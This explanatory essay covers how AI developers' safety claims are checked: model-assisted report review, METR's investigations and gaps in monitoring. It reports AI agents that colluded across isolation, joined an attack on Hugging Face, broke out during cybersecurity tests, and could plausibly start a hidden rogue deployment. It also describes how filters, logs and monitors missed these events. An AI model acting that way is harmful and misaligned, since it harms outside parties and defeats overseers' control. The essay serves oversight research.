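For the August report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the model found the section it was reviewing largely candid, but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one part. It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that could have been described in abstract form. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said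 it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail with more time.

So the check quickly found real faults, but it couldn't delay publication. Claude also opened by acknowledging its conflict of interest, since it was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. If those models share a blind spot, the reviewer may have it too. Anthropic could test the reviewer by putting a few false statements into a draft and counting how many it finds.

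Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and withholds so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. To meet it, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress must have roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic (2026) changed the rules on April 29 so that the trust can also request a review. The trust had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

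Anthropic voluntarily invited reviewers in its 2025 pilot. An internal stress-testing team and METR saw all the text that Anthropic had cut from the public version and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate.

### What outsiders have been able to see

METR has had more access to AI developers than most outsiders. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

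It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The evidence included incidents that companies had reported privately to METR and that weren't in public databases.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and a company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to withdraw. METR also admits that it needs good relationships with developers. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible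 nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

In July and August METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Each person would have had to read about 70 very long transcripts a day to cover them all on site, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

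The team found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice after they questioned the data and pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete. Recording these limits therefore led to better evidence.

Critics still thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. The investigation covered mainly one week and seven agreed questions, and left out earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact private information, so some critics objected to calling the report independent. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't establish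 how unusual the week was.

Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own break-ins is broader. According to Anthropic, it runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information. However, access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its overall conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgement and can't check it.

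The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the causes of the worst ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. That would help with incidents somebody has noticed.

### When no report arrives

Every check so far depends on a person who knows about the problem or a record that contains it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the setting that kept the filters from running also switched off logging, so nothing reached reviewers.

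An incident count for those platforms would have been zero for eleven months. The threat model didn't help either, because Anthropic's February report had not considered them as a place where harm could start. Comparing the frontline evidence with the top-down assessment would have shown perfect agreement, because both had the same gap.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though finding none in 30 is consistent with such misuse in as many as one in ten of the red-teaming transcripts. The reassurance also depends on how much the scan missed.

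The company concluded more broadly that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It now rates the risk in February as "low" instead of "very low".

A developer can look for gaps like this without waiting for a report. It could list every route to a model and test each one daily with a harmless message that the filter should block. If the block doesn't appear in the logs, an engineer would get an alert. Even a week's delay in finding such a gap matters when there are roughly 400,000 exchanges a day.

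### Checking whether the process works

A developer can check whether its ratings are reliable by scoring old forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

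Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, so the developer needs to forecast things that happen often enough to check, such as next quarter's deletions, backup test results or how many planted cases a monitor will catch. If it gave 40 events a 10% chance each, about four should happen. If the forecasts were sound and the events independent, ten or more would happen only about one time in 200. A team that fails this test on ordinary events has given no reason to trust its estimate for catastrophes, although passing wouldn't prove that estimate right.

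After every surprise, the developer should also ask which channel should have caught it first. Anthropic has published enough about its own record to try answering that question.

| Surprise | Channel that should have caught it | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Automated review of test transcripts | It generally covered only a sample |
| A fourth break-in, from January | The July search of past tests | The search missed a set of transcripts |
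| Contractor chats without filters | The filters' own logs | Logging was off too |
| Flawed training tasks that stayed in use | Staff who review automated flags | In some cases they dismissed correct flags as false alarms |

Anthropic disclosed the last of these in August and is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. A more sensitive monitor might have made that case worse, since the reviewers were already struggling with the flags they had. The other three resulted from gaps in monitoring coverage, so better-trained reviewers would not have prevented them.

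Finally, the developer should check whether reports drop before a launch. The invented developer's staff normally file 24 deletion reports a quarter, or about seven in four weeks. If they file only two in the four weeks before a launch, chance alone would produce a count that low about one time in 45. The agents may have improved, or staff may have run fewer sessions while they finished the product, so the developer should check the session count and the monitor's confirmed flags. If both are steady, people have probably stopped reporting. Later reports can confirm this if they jump in the week after the launch and most describe deletions from before it, which would show that staff were waiting until the launch was over.
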